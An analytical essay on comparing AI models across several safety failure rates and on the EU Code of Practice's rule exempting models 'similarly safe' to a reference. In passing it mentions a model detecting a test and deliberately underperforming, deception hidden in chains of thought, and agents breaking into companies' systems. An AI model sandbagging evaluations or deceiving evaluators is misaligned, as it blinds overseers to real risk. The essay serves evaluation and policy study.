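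Bounded weights are least suitable for rare, severe harms because the differences between models' rates are tiny. Suppose one model helps with a biological weapon in 0.02% of attempts and another in 0.01%. Even with the largest weight that the 0.125 minimum allows, this difference counts no more than a 0.05-point difference on any other criterion. The evaluator would have to convert the rates to a common scale of harm before setting bounds.

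### Ignoring small shortfalls

A tolerance rule ignores shortfalls up to a fixed size $\delta$, much as a non-inferiority margin does in a statistical test. One model ranks above another if it trails by at most $\delta$ on every criterion and leads by more than $\delta$ on at least one. With a tolerance of 1 point, A ranks above C because it trails by 1 point on two criteria and leads by 4 points on jailbreak success. The other incomparable pairs remain incomparable.

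A tolerance of 2 points also puts E above D, but it removes two dominance results. A's leads over B and B's leads over D are all 2 points or less, so A ties with B and B ties with D. A still ranks above D, because D's jailbreak rate is 4 points higher. A developer who replaced A with B and then B with D would pass a 2-point check both times but end up with a model that fails more often than A on every criterion. Ten such replacements could add 20 points to a failure rate.

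Comparing each new version with a fixed reference model, instead of with its predecessor, limits the total decline to the tolerance allowed in a single comparison. The choice of reference therefore matters under any rule that accepts a new model because it is about as safe as an old one, such as the rule in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

A fixed reference doesn't help when several models are candidates at the same time, because the rule can go round in a circle. Take three more invented models and three criteria:

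| Model | Harmful compliance | Jailbreak success | Knowing falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| R | 4 | 5 | 3 |

With a tolerance of 1 point, P ranks above Q because it leads by 2 points on harmful compliance and trails by only 1 point on each of the others. By the same rule, Q ranks above R and R ranks above P.

### Better on most criteria

Another rule ranks one model above another if it is better on more criteria. Corne and Knowles (2007), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, call this the "favour" relation and credit it to Drechsler and colleagues. In the running example, A beats E by three criteria to one, and B beats E by two to one, with a tie on unauthorised action. The other four pairs split two to two.

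The rule gives every criterion one vote and ignores the size of each lead. Like a weighted average, it is therefore sensitive to duplicate criteria. Adding a second jailbreak test with the same results as the first would change five of the six pairwise results. It would break all four ties, putting A and B above C, and E above C and D, and it would turn B's win over E into a tie.

The majority rule can also produce a cycle. Among P, Q and R, Q beats P on jailbreak success and knowing falsehood, R beats Q on harmful compliance and knowing falsehood, and P beats R on harmful compliance and jailbreak success. The tolerance rule ranked the same three models in a cycle in the opposite direction, because it counts only large leads, while under the majority rule two small leads outweigh a large one.

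Real models produce such cycles too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, studied results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three models had these scores:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Length of answer in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
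| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so majority rule over these three metrics produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, for sets of one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the majority results formed a consistent ranking in 81% of the cases they tested. They also give conditions that rule cycles out. One such condition is that the number of criteria is odd and the models can be placed in a single order where each criterion's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance on either side.

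When a cycle appears, Drechsler's method merges the models in it into one group and ranks the groups. Corne and Knowles warn that all the models may then collapse into a single group. Gordienko and colleagues instead suggest shortlisting the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. Of the 80 OpenML data sets they tested, 40 had a full ranking and another 21 had a single overall winner. In 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models.

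A related idea, which Corne and Knowles credit to di Pierro, is to check whether a model stays nondominated when the evaluator leaves out some criteria. A and C are nondominated on any three of the four criteria, but E is dominated when jailbreak success is left out. But if jailbreaks are the main way people get dangerous help from a model, that one criterion may be the best reason to choose E.

### Priorities, limits and vetoes

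People who hold that one criterion comes before all the others can use a lexicographic order, which compares two models on the most important criterion and goes on to the next only if they tie. *COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025), which presents a method for choosing among machine-learning models, gives it as an example of a rule that ranks all score profiles without a formula for an overall score. With unauthorised action first, then jailbreak success and then harmful compliance, the five models rank A, E, B, C, D. With harmful compliance first, they rank C, A, B, D, E, and the other three criteria don't affect the ranking because no two models tie on it.

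The rule assumes that no improvement on a lower-ranked criterion can make up for even the smallest shortfall on a higher-ranked one. If harmful compliance comes first, a model that does better on it by a hundredth of a point ranks higher even if its jailbreak rate is 50 points worse. Test results are rarely precise enough to support a lead that small, so an evaluator might want to treat near-ties on the first criterion as ties.

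That change can produce cycles. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a study of whether inconsistent preferences leave people open to exploitation, gives an example about coffee. Suppose you judge coffee first by taste and, when you can't taste a difference, by which cup has less sugar. You can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so you prefer one lump to two and two to three. But you can taste the difference between one and three, and you prefer three.

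Minimum standards avoid this problem. Suppose the evaluator ranks all models that meet the earlier 10% limit on every criterion above all models that don't, and uses dominance within each group. A, B and E then rank above C and D, and the only pairs left unranked are A and E, and B and E. This method always produces a consistent order and never contradicts dominance.

This assumes that crossing the limit matters more than anything else. C fails because of its 12% jailbreak rate, so it ranks below B even though it has a third of B's harmful compliance. A jailbreak rate of 10.1% would have had the same effect. Limits are easier to defend if they come from outside the comparison. In an example from Javaloy and colleagues, a regulator caps a measure of unfairness at 0.02 and the user chooses among the classifiers that comply.

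Outranking methods combine a vote with a veto. Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In its basic form, one model outranks another if two conditions hold:

- The criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight.
- It doesn't trail by more than a set amount on any criterion.

With equal weights, a threshold of three quarters of the weight, and a veto for any shortfall of more than 4 points, A outranks E because it is better on three criteria and trails by only 3 points on jailbreak success. B is also at least as good as E on three criteria, but it trails by 5 points on the fourth, so the pair stays incomparable. The four dominance results still hold, and the four pairs that split two against two remain incomparable.

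A high voting threshold makes cycles less likely. In a cycle of $k$ models without ties, each criterion can favour at most $k-1$ of the $k$ steps, because its scores can't improve at every step and still return to where they started. At least one step therefore has at most $(k-1)/k$ of the total weight in its favour. For three models that is two thirds, so a threshold of three quarters rules out cycles like the one between P, Q and R, but it still allows cycles of four models. The method also requires choosing weights, a threshold and a veto level, and each choice can determine the result for a pair.

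PROMETHEE I, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, also leaves some pairs unranked. It adds up how strongly a model beats all the others and, separately, how strongly the others beat it. One model ranks above another only if neither total is worse and at least one is better. If the strength of a win is simply the lead in percentage points and the criteria have equal weight, the totals are:

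| Model | Leads over the others | Shortfalls against the others |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 |
| B | 14 | 14 |
| C | 22 | 17 |
| D | 4 | 29 |
| E | 24 | 29 |

A ranks above every other model, and D ranks below every other. B, C and E remain incomparable with each other, because among these three a model with larger leads also has larger shortfalls. (PROMETHEE II subtracts the second total from the first and so ranks every pair. With these settings, it gives the same order as the equal-weight average.)

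However, the totals depend on which models take part. If E's developer withdraws it, B's totals become 8 and 9, and C's become 12 and 9, so C now ranks above B. Neither model has changed, and E's scores are no evidence about whether B or C is safer.

### Ranks instead of scores

Javaloy and colleagues are mainly concerned with units. They took 2,148 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with six performance tests and the carbon cost of running each model. Of these models, 487 were nondominated. The researchers then gave average performance and carbon cost equal importance and let four methods choose a model:

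| Method | Chosen model | Place on performance | Place on carbon cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Qwen2.5-32B | top 1% | top 87% |
| Sum after dividing by the maximum | GPT-2 | top 91% | top 0.05% |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Falcon3-7B | top 7% | top 21% |
| COPA | Qwen2.5-7B | top 17% | top 18% |

The two weighted sums used the same weights but gave the best scores to models at opposite ends of the trade-off, because the scaling determined which criterion had more influence.

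COPA avoids this by replacing each score with the share of models that do better on that criterion. If $u_i(A)$ is that share for model A, the method chooses the model with the smallest value of

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(w_i\,u_i(A)\big)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The number $p$ controls how much a single bad rank counts. At $p=1$, the formula is a weighted average of ranks. As $p$ grows without limit, the formula approaches the worst weighted rank.

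These are the numbers of better models on each criterion in the running example. Dividing them by five gives the shares.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Jailbreak success | Knowing falsehood | Unauthorised action | Total | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4 |

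With equal weights, the average rank gives the order A, C, B, E, D. The worst rank puts B ahead of C and ties C with D, even though C dominates D. Javaloy and colleagues note this weakness of the worst-rank version, which can choose a model that another one matches or beats on every criterion.

Ranks don't depend on units, but like averaged violation ratios, they depend on which models are included. Suppose B's developer enters a slightly worse variant of B, with rates of 4, 11, 7 and 2. The variant is better than C on jailbreak success and unauthorised action, which raises C's rank total from 6 to 8. B's total stays at 7, so B is now ahead of C.

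Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in real results. For one MMLU subject, they ordered 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 and had a speed between those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. This moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

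COPA treats the models as a random sample and a model's rank as an estimate of its place in a wider population. The standard error of that estimate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, where $n$ is the number of models. This limit is about 1 percentage point for 2,148 models and 11 points for 20. The few models that a safety evaluator compares are also hardly a random sample of any population. Ranks also don't show how large a failure is, so Javaloy and colleagues tell users to check the original scores before deciding.

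The next table shows how the rules rank the six pairs that dominance leaves unranked. Each letter is the higher-ranked model, and a dash means the pair is tied or unranked.

| Rule | A, C | A, E | B, C | B, E | C, E | D, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight at least 0.2 | A | A | – | – | – | E |
| Tolerance of 1 point | A | – | – | – | – | – |
| Better on most criteria | – | A | – | B | – | – |
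| Unauthorised action first, then jailbreaks | A | A | B | E | E | E |
| Limit of 10% on each criterion | A | – | B | – | E | E |
| ELECTRE, veto above 4 points | – | A | – | – | – | – |
| PROMETHEE I | A | A | – | – | – | E |
| COPA, average rank | A | A | C | B | C | E |
| COPA, worst rank | A | A | B | B | C | D |

Every rule in the table that ranks A against C or E puts A ahead. For each of the other four pairs, at least two rules give conflicting rankings. The case for choosing A is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular order among the rest, but it isn't conclusive, because a rule that put harmful compliance first would rank C above A.

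### Choosing without a complete ranking

In *Reason and Justice* (2016), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that a reasoned choice needs only a maximal option, not an optimal one. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. If the only two options are unranked, both are maximal and neither is optimal. A common objection to partial orders is that they can't guide a decision, because someone who must pick a model needs to know which one is best. Sen argues that this objection confuses the two standards.

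In the running example, A, C and E are maximal, and no model is optimal. Someone who accepts Sen's standard can choose any of the three but has no reason to choose B or D. An optimal option can also exist without a complete ranking. If every weight is at least 0.167, A is at least as good as all four other models, so the buyer can choose it even though B, C and E are still unranked among themselves.

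Sen illustrates his point with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. On the usual reading, the ass was indifferent between them. Sen prefers to think that it couldn't rank them and died waiting for an optimal choice, even though either haystack was clearly better than starving. In an earlier paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he makes the related point that people may have to choose before they have finished judging.

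The analogy with Buridan's ass works for AI models only if using one of them is better than using none. The ass had to eat, but a hospital can decide not to deploy a model. A buyer therefore needs a separate reason to think that at least one maximal model is acceptable, such as that it meets a fixed limit on each failure rate.

Sen also distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought might resolve, from assertive incompleteness, which remains after all the reasoning is done. His example of assertive incompleteness is a man who can save either the ancient city of Nineveh or a thousand people elsewhere, and who concludes that neither choice is at least as good as the other. Unresolved pairs of models are a tentative case, because more testing might settle them. Sen doesn't excuse people from trying to agree on weights or priorities for incomparable pairs, but he denies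 that reasoning must always produce a complete ranking. He accepts that people can't pick one of the maximal options by reasoning alone.

### A series of acceptable choices can end badly

Choosing any maximal option works for a single decision, but organisations replace their models repeatedly. Suppose a company uses A and its supplier offers E. The two are incomparable, so the company may switch. If the supplier later offers B, which is also incomparable with E, the company may switch again. If it switches both times, it ends up with B even though A, its original model, dominates B.

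Each switch looks defensible because it improves at least one criterion. The first lowers the jailbreak rate by 3 points, but the second raises it by 5. The second lowers harmful compliance and knowing falsehood, but by less than the first raised them, so all three rates end higher than they started. Because incomparability isn't transitive, two switches between incomparable models can lead to a model that the original dominates, even though dominance itself is transitive.

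The company could fix this by comparing each candidate with every earlier model, not only the current one, and rejecting the candidate if any of them dominates it. It would then refuse B because of A, but could still move from E to C or back to A. *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post about whether advanced artificial agents must behave as if they maximise expected utility, proposes a similar policy for agents with incomplete preferences. To avoid trading its way down to a worse result, such an agent should never choose something it considers worse than an option it has already turned down.

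One objection is that the policy introduces a ranking indirectly, because the company now acts as if it ranked E above B. In a sense it does, since another company that started with E and never had A could accept B. But the first company refuses B because it could have kept A, which has lower failure rates than B on all four criteria, and this reason requires no new judgement about weights. The objection is stronger if A is no longer available, because a company that can only choose between E and B gains nothing from A's lower rates, and B might suit it better.

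Keeping a full record need not take much work, because dominance is transitive and the company only has to check candidates against the nondominated models in its record. But the candidates and those models need scores from the same tests. When an evaluator replaces an outdated test, someone has to run the new one on the old models, which may be impossible if their developers have withdrawn them.

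A stricter policy would accept a new model only if it weakly dominates the current one. Each new model would then weakly dominate all its predecessors, so no criterion could ever get worse. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) studies choices that must be at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. But under this policy, the outcome would depend heavily on the order in which models arrive. A company that started with E could never replace it with any of the other four, including A, which nearly every rule in the earlier table ranks higher.

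The milder policy of checking each new model against all earlier ones allows a large decline on a single criterion. Suppose harmful compliance falls from 2% to 1.9% and then 1.8% over three releases, while jailbreak success rises from 8% to 20% and then 40%, and the other rates stay the same. No model dominates another, so each one passes. A fixed limit on jailbreak success, such as the 10% used earlier, would reject the second and third releases.

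## Dominance in the EU Code of Practice and in developers' release claims

The EU's rules for the most capable AI models include a comparison with a reference model. Under the AI Act, developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from highly capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the EU published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

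*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Every assessment covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

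### The reference model and the conditions for a new model

The developer applies Appendix 2 to one risk at a time. For a given risk, a model can serve as the reference if it meets three requirements:

- **Assessment.** The developer has completed the full process and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has the Model Report. A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication is exempt from this requirement.
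- **Visibility.** The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter takes this for granted for a developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A rival's closed model will therefore seldom qualify.
- **No contrary evidence.** There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

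A new model counts as similarly safe or safer than the reference if it meets three conditions of its own:

- **Scenarios.** The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- **Benchmarks.** The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
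- **Characteristics.** The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or affordances (such as access to tools) that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, turned these rules into sample text for developers in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The benchmark condition there is titled "Comparable or lower capabilities" and explicitly refers to capability benchmarks. The template also replaces affordances with differences in deployment.

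### What the developer may skip

| Duty | When the developer may skip it |
|---|---|
| Having independent outsiders evaluate the model before release | for any risk on which the model qualifies |
| Giving outside evaluators free access after release | for any risk on which the model qualifies |
| Updating the Model Report at least every six months, which applies only to a developer's most capable models | if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
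| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | if the model qualifies |
| Publishing a summary of the developer's safety framework | if all its models qualify |

The rule on publishing a Model Report summary doesn't specify whether a model must qualify on every risk to be exempt, or only on one. Requiring every risk seems the better reading, because otherwise a developer could omit a public summary of a model's biological risks when the model qualified only on manipulation. The chapter requires public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so some other models may not need one either.

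The developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report justifying how both models meet the criteria. None of the exemptions in the table covers the developer's own evaluations. METR's template goes further and allows "lighter-touch evaluations" that confirm the new model is still within established bounds, but it keeps the full assessment for any risk on which the model doesn't qualify. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

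Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explained the purpose of the clause in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). He imagined a developer releasing three sizes of model at once, named after Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it has little more to do for Sonnet and Haiku. A new flagship that beats its predecessors on dangerous capabilities will usually fail the benchmark condition and so need the full assessment.

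### The benchmark condition as a dominance test

Write $c_i(N)$ for the new model's score on benchmark $i$, $c_i(R)$ for the reference's score, and $\varepsilon_i$ for the difference that counts as negligible. The condition is then

$$c_i(N) \le c_i(R) + \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for every relevant benchmark } i.$$

This is weak dominance with a small tolerance, where lower scores are better.

"Lower" makes sense only if the benchmarks measure dangerous capability. On a test such as HarmBench, where a higher score can mean more refusals of harmful requests, a literal reading would favour the model that refuses less. The developer also decides which benchmarks are relevant, and leaving one out can make the condition easier to meet. The opinion article *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers' decisions about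 what counts as a conclusive evaluation shape a model's safety profile, but that nobody requires developers to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

Appendix 2 loosens the test by allowing minor increases, but tightens it by requiring developers to build in a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference. The chapter gives no number for the allowed increase or the margin.

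Suppose both models answer about 40% of questions correctly on a benchmark of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference is then 4.9 percentage points. If the developer must show at the one-sided 5% level that the new model is less than 2 points ahead, as in a non-inferiority test, the new model has to score about 6 points below the reference. If the new model only has to avoid a statistically significant increase, it can score up to 8 points above. With 2,000 questions, the cut-offs are about half a point below and 2.5 points above. The stricter reading fits the text better, because 8 points is hardly negligible and a safety margin should make the test harder to pass when results are uncertain.

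Because the test applies risk by risk, a developer could use a different reference for each risk. Take these invented scores on dangerous-capability tests:

| Model | Biological benchmark | Cyber benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 40 | 50 |
| Reference 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Reference 2 | 35 | 55 |

The new model can meet the benchmark condition against reference 1 for biological risk and against reference 2 for cyber risk, although it is incomparable with both. Appendix 2 doesn't rule this out. Using a different reference for each risk would do little harm if the risks were separate, but skill at hacking could also help a model escape human control. The developer must still judge the overall systemic risk acceptable, and could notice such a combination when doing so.

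The chapter's exemption from security measures, by contrast, depends on a comparison with a single model. Developers need not protect a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. If we read "inferior" as lower on every capability, the exemption covers exactly the models that some downloadable model dominates on capability. It would not be enough for one downloadable model to be better at biology and another at hacking. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model less capable than one anyone can download.

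### Whether lower capability means lower risk

Appendix 2 uses the same reasoning as the earlier example, in which a regulator who had cleared model B didn't need to check model A. If the reference model's risk is acceptable and the new model is no worse in any way that affects that risk, the new model's risk is acceptable too. Capability is only one of the factors that affect risk.

Suppose the reference model can answer 60% of dangerous questions correctly, and its safeguards let through 5% of all dangerous questions. A smaller model can answer 50% correctly, and its safeguards let through 30%. If the two rates are independent, an attacker gets a correct answer 3% of the time from the reference model and 15% of the time from the smaller one. The smaller model meets the benchmark condition but gives the attacker correct answers five times as often.

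The characteristics condition should stop this model from qualifying, because its safeguards are weaker. But that condition refers to *known* differences and sets no benchmark for safeguards or tendencies, so a developer who hasn't tested them thoroughly may know of no difference. Other parts of the chapter reduce this problem by requiring developers to test how well their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The safety margin also applies to the characteristics condition, though it is unclear how to add a margin to a judgement that two models have similar tendencies. A developer could make the comparison firmer by measuring the rates of jailbreak success, unauthorised action and similar failures on both models and requiring the new one to be no worse on each.

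A smaller model can also be riskier because of how people use it. It may be cheaper and faster, so an attacker can run many copies, or its developer may release the parameters, which lets users remove the safeguards. The chapter lists scalability, release strategy and vulnerability to the removal of safeguards among the sources of systemic risk. It also lists unreliability, which may be worse in a weaker model. A developer must consider all of these before claiming that the model qualifies, even if every capability score is lower.

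In comparisons between models, "model" means a single version, and versions may differ in their tools or safeguards. A result for the public version of a small model doesn't cover a version offered to selected users with fewer safeguards. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that trusted-access programmes, which provide such versions, may materially change a model's biological risk and receive less consistent attention than ordinary deployment.

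Low scores help the new model pass, so a developer who wants the exemption benefits from testing that model half-heartedly and getting the best possible results from the reference model. A new model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms would also look safer. The benchmarks in Appendix 2 fall under the chapter's rules for rigorous evaluation, which require developers to minimise both problems. The "lighter-touch" checks that developers run during training are exempt from those rules, so they can't replace these benchmarks. A fair comparison requires equal effort to draw out the abilities of both models.

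Even honest benchmark scores are an imperfect guide. METR cautions that they don't map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm. Appendix 2 carries a finding of acceptable risk from one model to another, whereas METR's template carries over a finding of possible high risk. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had decided as a precaution that these models might have reached a high level of biological risk. METR's sample text presumes that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks has reached that level too, unless better evidence shows otherwise. If the benchmarks mislead, this presumption may lead to unnecessary safeguards, while Appendix 2 could leave a dangerous model without outside evaluation.

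### Whether small declines can add up

A tolerance rule that compares each model with its immediate predecessor lets small declines in safety accumulate. Appendix 2 would allow this if a model that qualified as similarly safe could become the reference for the next one.

A model that skipped outside evaluation probably can't serve as a reference, because a reference needs a full assessment and such a model seems not to have had one. If a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to either find another or apply the whole chapter to the model that relied on it, including all the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. That wording implies that the earlier assessment was incomplete. If this is right, every later model must be compared with a fully assessed reference, and the tolerance applies only once.

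However, Appendix 2 doesn't explicitly bar such a model from becoming a reference. A developer might argue that its assessment was full because the chapter allowed the omissions. The AI Office could close this gap by stating that a model assessed under the exemptions for a given risk can't be a reference for that risk.

Risk can still increase over a series of full assessments. A slightly more capable model can undergo one, become a reference, and then be replaced by another slightly more capable model. But each time, the developer must show that the risk is acceptable under its own published or confidential criteria, with a safety margin. These criteria set an absolute limit on risk as long as the developer, which sets and can revise them, doesn't relax them.

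The exception for models marketed before the Code lowers the standard for a reference model. Such a model can serve as a reference even if it has had no full assessment, no finding that its risks are acceptable, and no Model Report. The developer needs only sufficient visibility into the model and no reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable. A new model may therefore avoid outside evaluation because it resembles an old one that nobody assessed under the chapter. The exception can't pass from one model to the next, because it doesn't cover models released later. It will become less useful to developers of frontier models over time, since their new models must score no higher than models from before July 2025, but it may remain useful for small models for years.

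Several models may depend on a single reference model, so new evidence against it can affect all of them. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* describes incidents from summer 2026 that might provide such evidence. Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI revealed an attack by one of its agents. If a model involved in such an incident were a reference for cyber risk, its developer would have to reconsider whether it still qualifies as one. A serious incident involving a "similar model", which the chapter defines to include reference models, can also require a Model Report update. The six months are therefore a deadline for replacing the comparison and don't entitle a developer to keep selling a model whose risks have become unacceptable.

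### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to check such claims since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In late August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies. It was reviewing their answers about safety and security in October, as Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests don't establish that any company broke the rules.

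The closest official guidance to Appendix 2 concerns marginal-risk clauses, which usually let a developer judge a model by how much risk it adds to what other models already cause. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade-press article, describes a July 2026 meeting with the Code's signatories at which the AI Office's position was that developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under such a clause, a developer could justify a dangerous model because a rival's is just as dangerous, whereas Appendix 2 normally requires a reference model whose own risk is acceptable. The exception for older models is closer to a marginal-risk clause, because it relies on a model's presence on the market in place of a full assessment.

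At the same meeting, the AI Office explained that evidence about how people use a model can feed into the risk assessment after release. This evidence could reveal a difference from the reference model that the benchmarks missed. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interpreted in detail the chapter's rules on who within a company is responsible for risk. Similar guidance on Appendix 2 could settle how large a negligible margin is and whether one risk is enough to avoid publication.

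Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers use Appendix 2, because developers send the justification to the AI Office and may not have to publish a summary. Outsiders who want to check a claim that one model is as safe as another may therefore never see the scores.

### Checking an overall safety claim against a predecessor

When a new flagship model doesn't qualify under Appendix 2, the developer need not compare its safety scores with its predecessor's in the Model Report. The developer must describe in general terms how the model differs from its other models, and compare scores across versions of the same model and across test settings. A developer can meet these requirements and still leave readers unable to check a claim that the new model is safer than the old one.

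Suppose a developer replaces model E from the invented example with model A and announces that A is its safest model so far. The table below shows the test results for each criterion, again using Fisher's exact test at the 1.25% level and separate samples of prompts for each model.

| Criterion | E's rate | A's rate | A with 500 prompts | A with 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 6% | 2% | better | better |
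| Jailbreak success | 5% | 8% | unresolved | worse |
| Knowing falsehood | 9% | 5% | better | better |
| Unauthorised action | 2% | 1% | unresolved | better |

With 500 prompts, the developer could truthfully announce that A is significantly better on two criteria and not significantly worse on any. A reader might take this to mean that A dominates, but the larger test shows that A is easier to jailbreak. The developer could still defend "safest overall" by citing A's lower equal-weight average, but a customer who cares mainly about jailbreaks could reject those weights.

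An overall risk rating can hide the same conflict. Samwald and colleagues allow developers to express risk as a single grade, such as "moderate", or as separate grades for probability and severity. If a successor makes harm less likely but more severe, the two models are incomparable on the pair of grades, but the developer may give both the same overall rating. Two models can also share a grade while differing on every underlying test, so an unchanged rating doesn't show that the successor is at least as safe.

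Campos noticed a similar pattern in developers' safety practices before the Code took effect. Each company had picked its own mix, with some covering persuasion and others cyber risks, and none was better than all the others on every axis. He expected the Code to raise standards by making every developer cover the same set of risks. This would also make comparisons easier, but only if developers used compatible tests. GovAI found that biological-risk evaluations are hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

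Some differences between a model and its successor don't appear in failure rates. Many current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which evaluators can check for signs of deception. The chapter gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of a change that developers should report, because it affects how well anyone can assess the safeguards. If legibility counted as a criterion, a successor with less legible reasoning couldn't dominate its predecessor, even if all four failure rates fell. The lower rates would also be less reliable, especially for knowing falsehood, since evaluators might be catching fewer of the new model's lies.

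## Reporting comparisons when most pairs are incomparable

When most pairs are incomparable, an evaluator can replace an overall claim such as "our safest model so far" with three short tables and a diagram. Those below use the invented example with its four original criteria. They assume 2,000 prompts or tasks per model on each criterion, observed rates equal to those used so far, and the tests and 2-point margins described earlier.

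### Profiles, verdicts and reversals

The first table gives each model's safety profile in percent, with 95% confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Jailbreak success | Knowing falsehood | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (1.5–2.7) | 8 (6.9–9.3) | 5 (4.1–6.0) | 1 (0.6–1.5) |
| B | 3 (2.3–3.8) | 10 (8.8–11.4) | 6 (5.0–7.1) | 2 (1.5–2.7) |
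| C | 1 (0.6–1.5) | 12 (10.6–13.5) | 4 (3.2–5.0) | 3 (2.3–3.8) |
| D | 4 (3.2–5.0) | 12 (10.6–13.5) | 7 (6.0–8.2) | 3 (2.3–3.8) |
| E | 6 (5.0–7.1) | 5 (4.1–6.0) | 9 (7.8–10.3) | 2 (1.5–2.7) |

Readers may mistake the order of the rows for a ranking, so the evaluator should state that the order is alphabetical.

The second table gives the verdict on each pair, with the row model first. These verdicts can't be read off the intervals above, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

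| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dominates | incomparable | dominates | incomparable |
| B | | unresolved | unresolved | incomparable |
| C | | | dominates | incomparable |
| D | | | | incomparable |

On the observed scores, 4 of the 10 pairs are comparable. The tests establish three of those four relations but leave the fourth, B over D, unresolved. The evaluator should report both numbers, because a low share of established relations can result from small tests as well as from real conflicts between criteria.

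The nondominated set is already known to be A, C and E, even though two pairs are still unsettled. A dominates B and D, and E is incomparable with every other model. Only C's place could be in doubt, but B can't dominate C because C has an established lead over B on harmful compliance.

A Hasse diagram of the established relations looks like this:

```
  A       C       E
 / \     /
B   \   /
     \ /
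      D
```

The earlier diagram for exact scores had no line from A to D, because B lay between them. Here the tests haven't shown that B dominates D, so A needs its own line to D. Before drawing such a diagram, the evaluator should check that the verdicts are transitive, since verdicts made with a margin sometimes aren't.

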